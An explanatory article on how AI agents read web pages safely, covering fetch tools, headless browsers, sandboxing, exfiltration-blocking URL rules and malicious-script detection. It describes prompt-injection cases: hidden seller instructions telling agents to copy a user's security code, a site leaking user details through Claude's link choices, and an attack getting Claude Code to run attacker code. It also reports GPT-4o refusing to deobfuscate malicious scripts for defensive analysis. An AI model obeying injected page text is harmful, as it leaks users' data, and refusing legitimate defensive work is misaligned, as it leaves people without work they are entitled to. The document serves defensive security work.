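# Running web page scripts safely for AI agents: headless browsers, script analysis and isolation

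## What a page's scripts do, and what can go wrong when an agent runs them

A browser builds a web page on the visitor's own machine from files that one or more servers send. Some of these files hold text, pictures and styling. Others hold scripts, which are programs written in JavaScript that the browser runs. Scripts open menus and scroll maps, and on many sites they also load the text that the visitor came to read.

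An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, such as opening a page or clicking a button, to carry out a task for a user. When it opens a web page, it receives the same files as a person's browser. The agent's operator can let the page's scripts run, which means executing code written by strangers, or disable them and use only what the page contains without them.

### From request to readable page

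MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, describes how a browser loads a page. The browser looks up the numerical address of the server that hosts the page, opens a connection to it, usually encrypted, and sends a request in HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate. The server replies with HTML, which is text with tags that mark headings, paragraphs, links and other elements.

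The browser then parses the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree in memory with a node for each element of the page. Scripts can read and change this tree. While parsing, the browser also requests the other files that the page refers to. It keeps parsing while images load, but when it reaches a script, it stops parsing to download and run the script, unless the page's developer has marked it as safe to run later. Kosaka explains in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that the browser waits because a script can change the whole structure of the document.

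The browser then combines the DOM with the page's style rules, works out the size and position of every visible element, and paints the result as pixels. It also keeps an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the DOM that screen readers use.

A page can keep changing after all this, because its scripts may request more data from a server at any time and write the replies into the DOM. Browsers signal a "load event" once the page and the files it depends on have arrived. But *Navigations*, part of the manual for the browser-control library Playwright, warns that modern pages do much of their fetching after that event and that "there is no way to tell that the page is loaded".

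Rendering a page means going through this sequence as a browser does, including styles, layout and, unless someone has turned them off, scripts. A plain fetch only downloads the HTML and extracts the text, without running anything. PyPI's *Fetch MCP Server* describes one such tool, which converts a page's HTML into markdown, a light text format, and by default gives the model at most 5,000 characters at a time. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation says that a similar tool, which Claude models can call, does not support websites that JavaScript renders dynamically.

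An agent that needs to render a page normally uses a headless browser, which is a real browser that a program controls and that runs without a window. Kvitek explains in *Chrome Headless mode* that Chrome's headless mode was once a separate implementation but now shares its code with the ordinary browser. Headless mode should therefore show an agent much the same page as a person would see in Chrome, and it has Chrome's bugs as well as its protections.

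The model has no direct access to the browser's memory, so the agent's software has to convert the rendered page into text or images. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) compares the usual formats. Text from the DOM is complete but bulky. On one page, a single form field took more than 100 lines of HTML. The accessibility tree reduced the same field to a few lines, but it leaves out controls that the site's developers never labelled. Screenshots preserve the layout, but models that work from them tend to miss small targets such as the days in a calendar. The choice of format also affects security, because each one exposes the model to different kinds of hidden text.

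### One product page, read several ways

Suppose an online shop sells a kettle, and an agent has to find out what it costs and whether buyers like it. The shop's server answers the request for the product page with this:

```html
<html>
  <head><title>Steel kettle, 1.7 litres</title></head>
  <body>
    <div id="app"></div>
    <script src="/shop.js"></script>
  </body>
</html>
```

The `div` is an empty container. When `shop.js` runs, it makes three requests to the shop's server, for the price, the buyers' reviews, and the description, which an independent seller wrote. It puts each reply into the container as it arrives. web.dev's *Rendering on the Web* (2019) calls this design client-side rendering, in which the browser uses JavaScript to build a page that the server could have sent ready-made. The kettle page is a made-up example, but the design is common. Google's *Understand the JavaScript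 SEO basics*, a guide for site owners, includes sample code in which a script requests a product's record and then shows the details on the page.

| How the agent reads the page | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain fetch | The title, and no body text |
| Headless browser, scripts off | The title, and a blank page |
| Headless browser, scripts on, captured at the load event | The title, and whichever of the three replies have arrived by then |
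| Headless browser, scripts on, captured after all three replies | The title, price, reviews and seller's description |

A headless browser with its scripts off gains nothing here over a plain fetch, since layout and styles have no content to work on.

The plain fetch also fails without reporting an error, because the server has answered the request successfully. If the shop had withdrawn the kettle, the server might well send the same shell with the same success code, since sites of this kind often rely on the script to detect a missing product. Google notes that returning a meaningful status code can be impossible or impractical for such sites. An agent that relied on a plain fetch would then be unable to tell whether the kettle was still on sale.

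An agent that runs a page's scripts has to decide when to stop waiting for them. Kvitek's *Chrome Headless command-line reference* lists two relevant settings. One captures the page after a fixed number of milliseconds, even if it is still loading. The other fast-forwards the page's own timers, so that if a script waits 42 seconds before showing something, the agent doesn't have to. Neither setting checks whether the reviews are on the page. Playwright can wait for specific text to become visible, which works well for a tester who knows the page but less well for an agent that has never seen it.

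Many pages are easier to read because they use server-side rendering: the server sends finished HTML, and a plain fetch gets everything. Many sites combine server-side and client-side rendering through hydration, in which the server sends finished HTML and scripts then make it interactive. According to web.dev, most of these systems also embed the page's underlying data in script tags in the document. A tool that keeps the raw HTML can therefore sometimes read the data without running any code. How much an agent loses by leaving scripts off depends on which of these designs a site uses.

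### What the browser lets a script do

JavaScript on its own can only compute, as Van Acker and Sabelfeld observe in *JavaScript Sandboxing*, a survey of ways to restrict scripts. To do anything else, a script must use the interfaces that the browser provides. These let it rewrite the DOM, send the browser to another page, exchange data with remote servers, store data on the visitor's machine and read details of the device. Browsers also offer access to the microphone and camera.

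The main limit on what scripts can do is the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops scripts from one site reading another site's data. web.dev's *same origin policy* defines an origin as a scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host name and port, and two pages share an origin only if all three match. If the agent has the user's webmail open in one tab and the kettle page in another, the shop's script cannot read the mail.

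The policy protects sites from each other, but it doesn't protect a site from the scripts its own developers include. If the shop loads an advertising script from another company, that script runs with the shop's origin and, as Van Acker and Sabelfeld stress, has the same access as the shop's own code. It could change the kettle's price in the DOM before the agent reads it. On a webmail page, a third-party script could read the mail and send it elsewhere.

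### Four kinds of harm

Four things can go wrong when an agent opens a page, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

Code on the page can attack the browser and, through it, the machine. Browsers are very large programs, and a bug in one may let a carefully built script escape JavaScript's limits and run any instructions the attacker chooses. The standard protection is a sandbox, which limits the files, system calls and network addresses that code inside it can reach. When Google launched Chrome, Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) described the browser's sandbox as a way to keep such an attacker from reading or changing the user's files. The design documents of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explain how the sandbox works on Windows. Page content runs in processes with almost no rights of their own. For certain operations outside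 those rights, such a process must send a request to a more privileged process, the broker, which checks it against a fixed policy. According to the same documents, a bug in the operating system can let malicious code past the sandbox, and a command-line switch can turn the sandbox off altogether.

This harm depends on scripts more than the other three do, because a script gives the attacker fine control over what the browser does and when. But a malformed image or strange markup can also trigger a bug, and Chrome runs HTML rendering inside the same sandbox as JavaScript. Turning scripts off reduces the attack surface, and a plain fetch reduces it further because it needs no layout engine or image decoder.

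Scripts can also do harm through the agent's network access. The agent's browser may run on a company's network or in a data centre, where it can reach administration panels and databases that outsiders cannot. Getting such a machine to send requests to internal addresses on an outsider's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The same-origin policy only partly protects against this. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, it allows a page to send GET and POST requests to other origins but blocks PUT and DELETE requests, and it restricts what the page can read of the replies. A POST request can therefore still change a setting on an internal machine, even if the page cannot read the reply.

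SSRF needs no script, because an image tag that points to an internal address is enough to make a browser send a request there. A plain fetch tool has the same weakness, and a catalogue entry for the *Fetch MCP Server* includes a warning that the tool can reach local and internal addresses. A plain fetch tool also lacks the protection of the same-origin policy, which browsers enforce. If it follows a link or redirect to an internal page, it will read the reply and pass it to the model unless its developers have added their own check.

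The third harm is prompt injection, which affects the model, not the machine. It occurs when an agent reads content containing text that the model treats as an instruction. The kettle's seller could end the description with a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend this kettle over all others, or to open the user's mail and copy the latest security code into a review. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same input, so it may follow instructions that came from the page.

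An attacker can do this with text alone. Vardanyan describes instructions in white letters on a white background and in HTML comments, which browsers never display. Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model depends partly on how the agent reads the page. As Kosaka explains, an element styled not to display stays in the DOM but is left out of the layout. An agent that reads DOM text may therefore take in a sentence that no screenshot would show. Scripts matter here mainly because they can deliver the text. On the kettle page, the description arrives only if `shop.js` runs, so a plain fetch misses both the description and the injected sentence. If the server had put the description in the HTML, a plain fetch would have picked up both.

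Neither of the browser's own protections helps much with prompt injection. The injected text leaves the sandbox legitimately, in the output the agent asked for. The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the agent, which can read a page on one site and act on another if it has access to several of the user's accounts. Vardanyan cites security vendors who make this point about browsers with built-in AI agents.

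Last, a site can identify its visitor. Every request reveals a network address, and most also carry a "user-agent" line that names the software making the request. Some tools disclose in this line that they are automated. Docs.rs' *mcp-server-fetch 0.1.0*, the documentation of one fetch tool, lists a user-agent line that contains the word "Autonomous" and another for fetches that a user specified. A site can read all this without any script. Scripts can collect far more, and Van Acker and Sabelfeld mention battery level, processor details, sensor readings and precise timers. Together, such details can single out a machine or reveal an automated browser. Leaving scripts off does not make an agent inconspicuous either, because the shop's server will receive a request for the product page but none for `shop.js`.

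Identification affects the user's privacy. It also makes cloaking possible, which means serving different versions of a page to different visitors. A shop that recognises agents could quote them a higher price. An attacker could show the injected sentence only to agents, so that a person who checks the page finds nothing wrong.

Engineers can respond to these harms in four broad ways. They can leave scripts off and work from the HTML that the server sends. They can analyse each script first, by examining its code or running it under observation, and block those that look malicious. They can let the scripts run inside an isolated browser that the operator discards after the task. Or they can assume that any page may be hostile, with or without scripts, and limit what the agent is allowed to see and do.

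## The case for leaving scripts off

The simplest way for an agent to handle untrusted scripts is not to run them. It then doesn't have to judge which scripts are malicious, or need a sandbox strong enough to contain them. A filter or sandbox may fail without warning against attackers who use bugs that nobody else has found yet, but those attackers can't exploit a script engine that never starts.

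Leaving scripts off protects against more than bugs in the engine. A running script can send a request, time the reply and base its next request on the result, so it can probe a private network from the inside. A fetch tool only sends one request and perhaps follows a redirect. A script can also change a page after security software has checked it, for instance by replacing the text a minute later. Without scripts, the operator's software can check exactly the text that the model will read, and keep a copy of it.

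With scripts off, the agent can miss content that scripts load. On the kettle page, for example, a plain fetch returned only the title. Supporters of leaving scripts off would argue that missing the kettle's price is better than having the machine compromised. If the agent notices the gap, it can look for another source.

### From request to text

With Anthropic's fetch tool for developers, the model decides when to fetch a page, based on the user's request and the addresses available. Anthropic's servers then download the page and add its text to the conversation. The developer runs nothing, so a malformed page reaches Anthropic's machines rather than the developer's. An average page of 10 kB comes to about 2,500 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Developers can limit how much text is added, and the tool cuts off the rest.

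That cut can come before the page's main content. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a test by rhyannonjoy in which a 5,000-token limit ended the text among the navigation links, before the tutorial began. For another tutorial page, which depended on scripts, the tool returned the title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder, but not the code examples in Python, Java and other languages. As the report's title indicates, Claude itself interpreted the results, so they serve better as illustrations than as measurements.

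Newer versions of the tool let Claude write and run code that filters a page before the text reaches the model. This reintroduces code execution, but the code comes from the model, not the page.

OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a tool whose three actions are searching the web, opening a page and finding text within it. Developers can turn off live access so that the tool uses only stored copies. ChatGPT has a similar setting for some organisations. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that, under this setting, content that depends on scripts may be incomplete and stored pages can still contain malicious instructions.

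Google's equivalent first looks for the page in an internal index and downloads the live page only if the index doesn't have it. Google's *URL context* says the tool can read HTML, PDFs, images and JavaScript files, but doesn't say whether it ever runs a page's scripts. For both companies, outside tests provide better evidence of whether their tools run scripts.

### Which addresses the tool may fetch

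A site's owner can log every address that a visitor requests, so every web request sends information out. Suppose the kettle seller's description contains instructions for the agent to find the latest security code in the user's mail, then open a page on the seller's server with the code at the end of the address. That request would give the seller the code without running any script, so a fetch tool needs a separate defence against this leak.

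Anthropic restricts the tool to web addresses (URLs) that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the output of the developer's own tools, or earlier search and fetch results. An address that the model composed itself does not qualify. The seller's address with the security code attached has not appeared before, so the tool returns an error. The rule holds even if the model follows the injected instructions, because ordinary software checks the address.

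In *Claude API*, the software developer Simon Willison judged in September 2025 that the rule's ban on model-built addresses gave the most protection against common leaks. He also warned that many applications paste untrusted text into user messages, which the rule treats as safe. Output from the developer's tools can be just as unreliable, since a tool that runs model-written code returns whatever the code prints, which could be an address containing private data. The newest documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, describes a setting that lets developers exclude such sources. The fetch tool also rejects addresses that appear to contain a password or an access key, unless the key appeared in the developer's instructions or the text of a user's message.

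The rule also accepted links inside fetched pages, which left another gap because an agent that picks one link out of several reveals information by its choice. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a site that Ayush Paul built to exploit this. Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer from the links that Claude followed. The site showed its instructions only to visitors whose user-agent line named Claude. Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetched. However, Anthropic still lists earlier fetch results as an allowed source by default in the version for developers. A developer whose agent handles private data should probably turn that source off.

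OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different test, in which an agent may load a URL automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact URL on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to have recorded a URL containing someone's security code. If there is no match, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers navigation in its browser, Atlas, and in its research agent, Deep Research.

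OpenAI argues that a list of trusted domains, though simpler, isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them. Anthropic, which lets developers set such lists, warns that a domain name can contain letters from a different alphabet that look identical to the expected ones.

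OpenAI's test doesn't completely close the link-choice gap either. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the test a significant improvement but notes that an attacker may already own pages that the crawler has recorded. The agent's choice among those pages still leaks a little information. The post suggests that agents should not open the same URL twice in a session, which would make it harder to extract much information by repeating the attack.

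Google takes the narrowest approach. Its tool retrieves only the URLs in the prompt and doesn't follow links inside those pages. But if the developer enables Google Search, the model can read pages from the search results too.

Rules about which addresses an agent may open work well for fetch tools, because every request the tool makes can pass through one check. But a page with running scripts sends its own requests, to addresses that its code assembles. If the agent types something into such a page, a script can send it anywhere, regardless of the rules on what the agent may open.

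### Which AI services run scripts

Many AI companies already leave scripts off when they collect pages. In December 2024, the web-hosting company Vercel and the search consultancy MERJ analysed traffic on Vercel's network from AI crawlers, the programs that gather web pages automatically, and checked the results against two job sites. None of the crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance or Perplexity rendered JavaScript.

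Some AI crawlers downloaded scripts without running them. On one of Vercel's own sites, script files made up 11.5% of the requests from ChatGPT's crawler and 23.84% of those from Claude's. Vercel thinks the companies probably collect the files as text for training models. Google's and Apple's crawlers did run scripts. Gemini relies on Googlebot, Google Search's crawler, which renders pages fully, and Apple's crawler also uses a browser.

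These companies may leave scripts off to save computing power, and the study doesn't establish that they consider scripts too dangerous to run. OpenAI's GPTBot alone made 569 million requests to Vercel's network in a month, and rendering that many pages in a browser would take far more computing power than downloading them.

It also mostly concerns background crawling, which may work differently from an assistant that has just received a link from a user. A newer test, Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?*, was online by July 2026 and covers the second case. The testers gave each of 12 assistants a secret link and asked for the reference number on the page. The HTML contained a false number, which a script replaced with the real one after requesting it from a second address. The real number appeared neither in the HTML nor in the script's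 code, so an assistant could report it only if its software had run the script. The server's logs provided a second check.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and Grok all gave the false number. Copilot's software downloaded the script but didn't run it. One of the machines Grok used ran the script, but Grok's answer didn't reflect the result. DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral gave the real number. The test used one site and one prompt per assistant, so any single result could be a fluke. But the logs are consistent with the answers in nearly every case, and the results for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Perplexity match the earlier study.

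Vercel's finding that Gemini could render pages seems to conflict with Search Engine World's result, but both may be correct. If the Gemini app works like Google's tool for developers, it checks Google's index first, and the index won't contain a secret page that nobody links to. Gemini might therefore see script-built text on pages that Googlebot has already rendered, but miss it on pages it has to download live. Search Engine World did not test a page that was already in the index.

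### What remains exposed

Even with scripts off, a fetch tool has to parse what it downloads, and an attacker may have designed the file to break the parser. PDFs are hard to parse safely because one file can hold fonts, images, compressed data and scripts of its own. Google accepts PDFs and four image formats, and up to 34 MB per URL. An operator whose agent only reads articles could accept only HTML and plain text. Parsers should also run in a stricter sandbox than a browser could work in, because turning a file into text requires no network access.

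An address that passes the tool's check can redirect to one that would fail it, so the tool has to check each new address or decline to follow the redirect. *Network web tools*, brewpirate's unofficial notes on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a fetch tool that takes the second, more cautious option. If a page redirects to a different host, the tool reports the new address and the model has to make a second request.

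Internal addresses need a separate check. Anthropic blocks private addresses, and Google excludes private networks and "localhost", the name a machine uses for itself. If developers run their own fetch tool, it needs to check the numerical address at the moment it connects. Checking the name in the URL isn't enough, because an attacker can point a public-looking name at a private machine, and can change where the name points after the check.

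Blocking scripts does not stop a page's text from misleading an agent. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, who also writes Embrace The Red, got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. Each began with a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. The agent ran the code with its own tools, which a ban on page scripts does not restrict. The address rules do not make a page trustworthy either. OpenAI presents its own check as a defence against one kind of leak, and relies on other measures against misleading or harmful instructions.

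### Styles and layout without scripts

A headless browser with scripts disabled is a middle option between a plain fetch and a full browser. It still loads stylesheets and images and works out the layout. Libraries such as Playwright offer this as a setting.

If the server sends finished HTML, a browser with scripts off gives the agent information that text extraction discards. The agent can see which price belongs to which product and which price the shop has crossed out. It can take a screenshot and read words inside a picture. It can tell which text the page's styles hide from visitors. Links and ordinary forms work without scripts, so the agent can often run a search on the site. The browser's sandbox and the same-origin policy still apply.

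In exchange, the operator has to run a layout engine, font handling code and image decoders, which a plain fetch avoids. The page's author also regains some control over network requests, because each image or stylesheet triggers another one, possibly to an internal address. Style rules can make requests conditional, for example by loading an image only on screens of a certain width, and the page's author then learns something about the visitor without any script. The operator therefore has to filter all of the browser's requests, not just the one the agent asked for.

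There is little evidence on how widely AI companies leave scripts off. Genbox's *Experiment*, a small independent test, found that OpenAI's GPTBot requested background images named in a page's styles but ran no scripts, while Anthropic's ClaudeBot read only the HTML. Genbox interprets GPTBot's behavior as a deliberate security choice by OpenAI. The image requests show that GPTBot processed the style rules, but they don't show whether it laid out the page or why OpenAI designed it this way.

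With scripts off, a page can also look different from what a person sees. Some sites use a style rule to hide text until a script reveals it, so a screenshot would omit words that a plain fetch returns. Conversely, a browser displays the contents of HTML's `noscript` element only when scripts are off. Adobe's *Make your AEM content visible to AI* advises site owners to put a summary there for AI crawlers, since ordinary browsers ignore it. An attacker could use the same element for instructions that most human visitors would not see.

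## The case for analysing scripts before running them

A ban on scripts blocks the kettle shop's price lookup along with any attack. If the agent's software could tell harmful scripts from harmless ones, it could block only the harmful ones and still give the agent the whole page. Security teams already sort scripts this way on a large scale. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Google uses to help find malicious code among millions of JavaScript files a day.

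Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the code and observes what it does. Many tools combine the two, because each fails on scripts that the other can handle.

### Reading the code

Suppose the shop's `shop.js` contains a function with these three lines, which request the seller's description and add it to the page:

```js
const reply = await fetch("/api/description/kettle");
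const words = await reply.text();
document.getElementById("app").append(words);
```

A static analyser first parses the code, splitting it into names, strings, operators and brackets and arranging them in a syntax tree. The first line becomes a declaration with two branches, one for the name `reply` and one for a call to `fetch`, with the address below the call. The tree leaves out spaces and comments, so an attacker gains nothing by changing them.

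The analyser can then trace how data moves through the tree, from sources to sinks. A source is a place where data of interest enters, such as a password field or a server's reply. A sink is a place where the data could do harm, such as a request to another server or a function that runs text as code. In the example, the data starts in the server's reply, passes through `reply` and `words`, and ends in the page. If it started in a password field and ended in a request to an unknown company, the analyser would report a theft.

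*Why Is an Australian Footballer Collecting My Passwords?*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a tool that uses taint tracking. The tool labels sensitive data, keeps the label attached when the script copies or changes the data, and raises an alarm if labelled data leaves the browser. It follows the data while simulating the script, so its analysis is not purely static. Over three months, one of the company's services detected more than 216,000 distinct attacks that sent data out, and 83% of them stole passwords.

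Some harmful scripts contain no single flow that identifies them as harmful, so many analysers also classify scripts by their features. A developer trains a program to distinguish malicious scripts from harmless ones, using examples that people have labelled. *Adversarially Robust and Interpretable Magecart Malware Detection* (2025) describes two early examples. ZOZZLE uses features of the syntax tree to estimate how likely a script is to be malicious. Prophiler uses features of a page's HTML, scripts and address to filter out harmless pages. Newer systems feed the syntax tree itself to a neural network.

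### Why no analyser can always be right

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a perfect analyser. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No analyser can determine, for every script, whether it will ever send the user's password to a stranger. Suppose one could. For any program P that doesn't touch passwords, we could write a script that runs P to its end and then sends the password to a stranger. This script steals the password exactly when P finishes, so the analyser could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

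The theorem still allows analysers that are useful but imperfect. An analyser may return "unknown" for some scripts, or it may reject every script it cannot prove harmless, which is safe but blocks many good scripts. Most everyday code is much easier to analyse than the theorem's worst case, but attackers can deliberately write scripts that are hard to analyse.

### Obfuscation and code that doesn't exist yet

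Obfuscation, the usual way to produce a hard case, rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is difficult to read. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into 20 techniques. Some are simple, such as replacing the number 123 with `683517 ^ 683398`, a calculation that gives the same result. Others restructure the whole script, for example by cutting it into pieces and adding a loop that jumps between them in a confusing order. One technique can write any script using only six different characters, made up of brackets, the plus sign and the exclamation mark. A campaign that used this technique infected 269,552 web pages in one month.

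Obfuscators also hide strings, which often contain the addresses a script contacts and the browser functions it calls. Jiang and colleagues explain that the most popular obfuscator among malware developers moves all strings into one table, shifts the table by an unknown number of places, and replaces each string with a call to a lookup function. That function rewrites itself on first use, so a compiler's standard methods for simplifying code don't work on it.

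JavaScript can also create new code while it runs. The function `eval` takes a string and executes it as a program. If the script decodes that string from hidden data, a static analyser has to reproduce the decoding before it can parse anything. If the string comes from a server after the check, the code isn't there to analyse. Zhou and colleagues found that their tool, JSimplifier, could undo 14 of the 20 techniques with static analysis alone, and 19 with controlled execution added. Undoing the last one, which meant restoring meaningful names, required a language model.

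An operator can't block every script that is hard to read, because some are legitimate. Companies obfuscate code to protect it from copying, for example. *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) cites an earlier finding that over 40% of the JavaScript on online platforms is either obfuscated or minified (made smaller by removing spaces and shortening names). The same earlier work found that obfuscation increased the rate at which detectors missed malicious scripts by 21.8%.

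Unit 42 found that a growing number of data-stealing scripts generate no code at run time, and suspects that attackers write them this way to avoid detectors that watch for run-time code generation. Several of these scripts escaped many vendors' scanners even though they used only simple obfuscation.

### Watching the code run

Even an unreadable script has to call the browser's ordinary functions to have any effect, and dynamic analysis records those calls. VisibleV8 is a modified version of Chrome's JavaScript engine that logs the browser functions a script calls and the properties it reads. PageGraph, from the makers of the Brave browser, records a page load as a graph that links each script to the elements it created or changed and the requests it sent. On the kettle page, either tool would show that `shop.js` requested a description and inserted the reply, even if the shop had obfuscated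 the file.

The weakness is that such a log covers only the paths through the code that actually ran. Consider a script with this condition:

```js
if (location.href.includes("checkout")) sendCardNumber();
```

If a script steals data only at the checkout, an analyser that opens the product page records nothing suspicious. Unit 42 found malware that activates only on pages containing checkout-related keywords. Other samples do nothing if they detect traces of debugging tools or if the browser reached the page by a direct visit, as a security crawler would. When Unit 42 published its findings in December 2023, four of its samples went undetected by every scanner on VirusTotal, which checks files with many vendors' products.

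Unit 42's tool forces scripts down paths they would not otherwise take, which exposes many hidden attacks. But Unit 42 notes that covering every path is often impossible even for an ordinary program. A malicious script can also require input that is hard to automate, such as the solution to a CAPTCHA.

Observing a page for longer makes little difference to the requests recorded. In *Blocking JavaScript Without Breaking the Web*, Amjad, Shafiq and Gulzar (2023) loaded pages for 20 seconds each and recorded which scripts sent which requests. Extending this to 90 seconds on 200 pages changed the number of requests by only 2% to 5%. But they did not click or scroll. An agent does both, and its first click on "Add to basket" may start code that did not run during any earlier analysis.

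Another drawback of dynamic analysis is that it has to run a script to check it, so the analyser needs its own sandbox. Zhou and colleagues execute pieces of code in a virtual machine without files or network access, and still recommend additional isolation for real deployments. An operator with a sandbox strong enough for hostile code might as well let the agent use the page inside it. If the agent's browser downloads the page again after the check, the server can send a different script, so the operator has to save the checked files and run those.

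### How well recent tools perform

Detectors score well on the test sets in their own papers. *Breaking Obfuscation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite heavily obfuscated scripts in readable form, then classifies the syntax tree with a neural network. It reached F1 scores of 94.64% and 97.71% on two benchmark datasets. The F1 score combines the share of malicious scripts that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1 in 10,000, the system found 4.82 times as many malicious scripts as the best competitor. This is a large gain, but the ratio doesn't show how many malicious scripts the system missed.

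Results can be much worse outside the test set. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) describes a detector that runs as a browser extension. When its developers tried it on eleven real pages, it raised false alarms on Wikipedia's article about security and on example.com, a nearly empty page meant for use in documentation. Two of its seven tests tend to raise alarms on ordinary pages, one on pages with external scripts and the other on pages with forms. Eleven pages are too few to estimate an error rate, but the developers say they still need to calibrate the system on popular sites.

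Larger tests exist for packages, the bundles of code that developers download and build into their own programs, but they are only a rough guide to page scripts. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors on 6,420 malicious packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The strongest detector caught 98.5% of those that sent data out, but only 62.5% of those that tampered with web pages. The study attributes the drop to the detectors analysing code meant for servers, while the attack happens in a browser. When another package scanner, *MalTotal* (2026), flagged a JavaScript package as malicious, it was right 89% of the time.

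Language models can often explain what an obfuscated script does. Chen and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 36,260 obfuscated programs made from solutions to programming exercises. The models had to return a readable version that still passed the exercise's tests, and on average they failed 37% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of them, failed on under 7% of the programs, while two conventional rule-based tools failed on about 16%. Almost all of the conventional tools' failures came from one obfuscation technique, which makes a script stop working if anyone reformats it.

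The models did much worse on real attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested 4,515 malicious scripts, checking whether each rewritten version still behaved the same way, for example by requesting the same addresses. The models succeeded in 15% of cases on average, against about 85% for the rule-based tools. GPT-4o scored 8%, largely because it refused to work on malicious code. Every tool did worse when techniques were combined. With six applied at once, GPT-4o got a fifth of the ordinary programs right and the other models about 2%.

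Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with somewhat newer models. On 400 samples, 300 of them malware from real attacks, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each produced valid code for 140 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 180. JSimplifier produced valid code for all 400. But valid code can still behave differently from the original, and JSimplifier preserved the behaviour of 83 of the 100 samples the researchers checked. Most of the errors arose in the step where a language model renames variables. In a separate test on 1,000 samples, that step also raised the average time per script from about 9 seconds to 87. Either delay would be a problem for an agent that is waiting for a page.

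Google's engineers concluded that a language model should do only part of the job. In CASCADE, Gemini finds the functions that hide the strings, and conventional software runs those functions in a sandbox and puts the original strings back. On 11,740 files that the engineers had obfuscated themselves, Gemini was correct for 99.56% of those for which it gave an answer. The conventional software finished on about 99% of files, in 2.3 seconds on average. To explain why they divided the work this way, the engineers describe asking a stronger Gemini model to decode a program that prints "world hello". The model worked out the right answer in its reasoning but then reported "hello world". CASCADE's narrow scope probably accounts for much of its accuracy, since it handles only the strings hidden by a single obfuscator.

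Training a model specifically for the task may also help. In *Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation*, Feng and Saha (2026) taught a small model the successive steps a conventional tool takes. It returned valid code for 10 of 20 test programs and correct code for 8, while the untrained model got 2 right. Feng and Saha call these results preliminary, and the test programs were among the smallest in the dataset.

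Models have become much better at programming since these tests, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they may still raise many false alarms when used as detectors. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a related task, recognising malicious input sent to websites. Models with high detection rates also flagged 28% to 40% of the harmless cases. Burp Suite, a conventional security scanner, caught 104 of 117 attacks with no false alarms on 75 harmless cases. A model that reads scripts is also exposed to prompt injection, because an attacker can put instructions for it in a comment.

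### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Malicious scripts are so rare on the web that even a very accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose an agent's browser encounters 100,000 scripts, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Scripts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
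| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 | 98,902 |

Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is 9%. The other 91% block harmless scripts. This happens even though the detector meets its specification, because there are 999 harmless scripts for every malicious one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than real ones. A test set with equal numbers of both would hide the problem, because 99% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

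The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. At 0.01%, the lowest rate that Liang and colleagues tested, it would flag about 10 harmless scripts, and roughly nine in ten alarms would be correct. The share of malicious scripts in this example, one in a thousand, is invented. If the real share is lower, the detector would need to be even more accurate.

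The effect on individual pages matters just as much to an agent. Amjad and colleagues counted 83 requests for scripts on the home page of livescore.com, a sports site. If a detector had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each script, independently of the others, it would block at least one harmless script on 57% of pages with that many scripts. The blocked script might only count visitors, but it could also be the one that loads the scores.

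An operator can reduce these errors by checking popular scripts once and recognising them afterwards by a digital fingerprint. This works well for files that thousands of sites share, but less well for a shop's own code, whose fingerprint may change with every update. A security team that studies attacks after the fact can review the remaining alarms by hand. An agent in the middle of a task has no one to review them, so its software has to block the script, run it anyway or interrupt the user.

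### Blocking some scripts, or parts of them

The damage from a false alarm depends on how much the software blocks. Amjad and colleagues studied this for visitor-tracking scripts on 100,000 websites. Ad blockers already try to remove such scripts while keeping the rest of the page.

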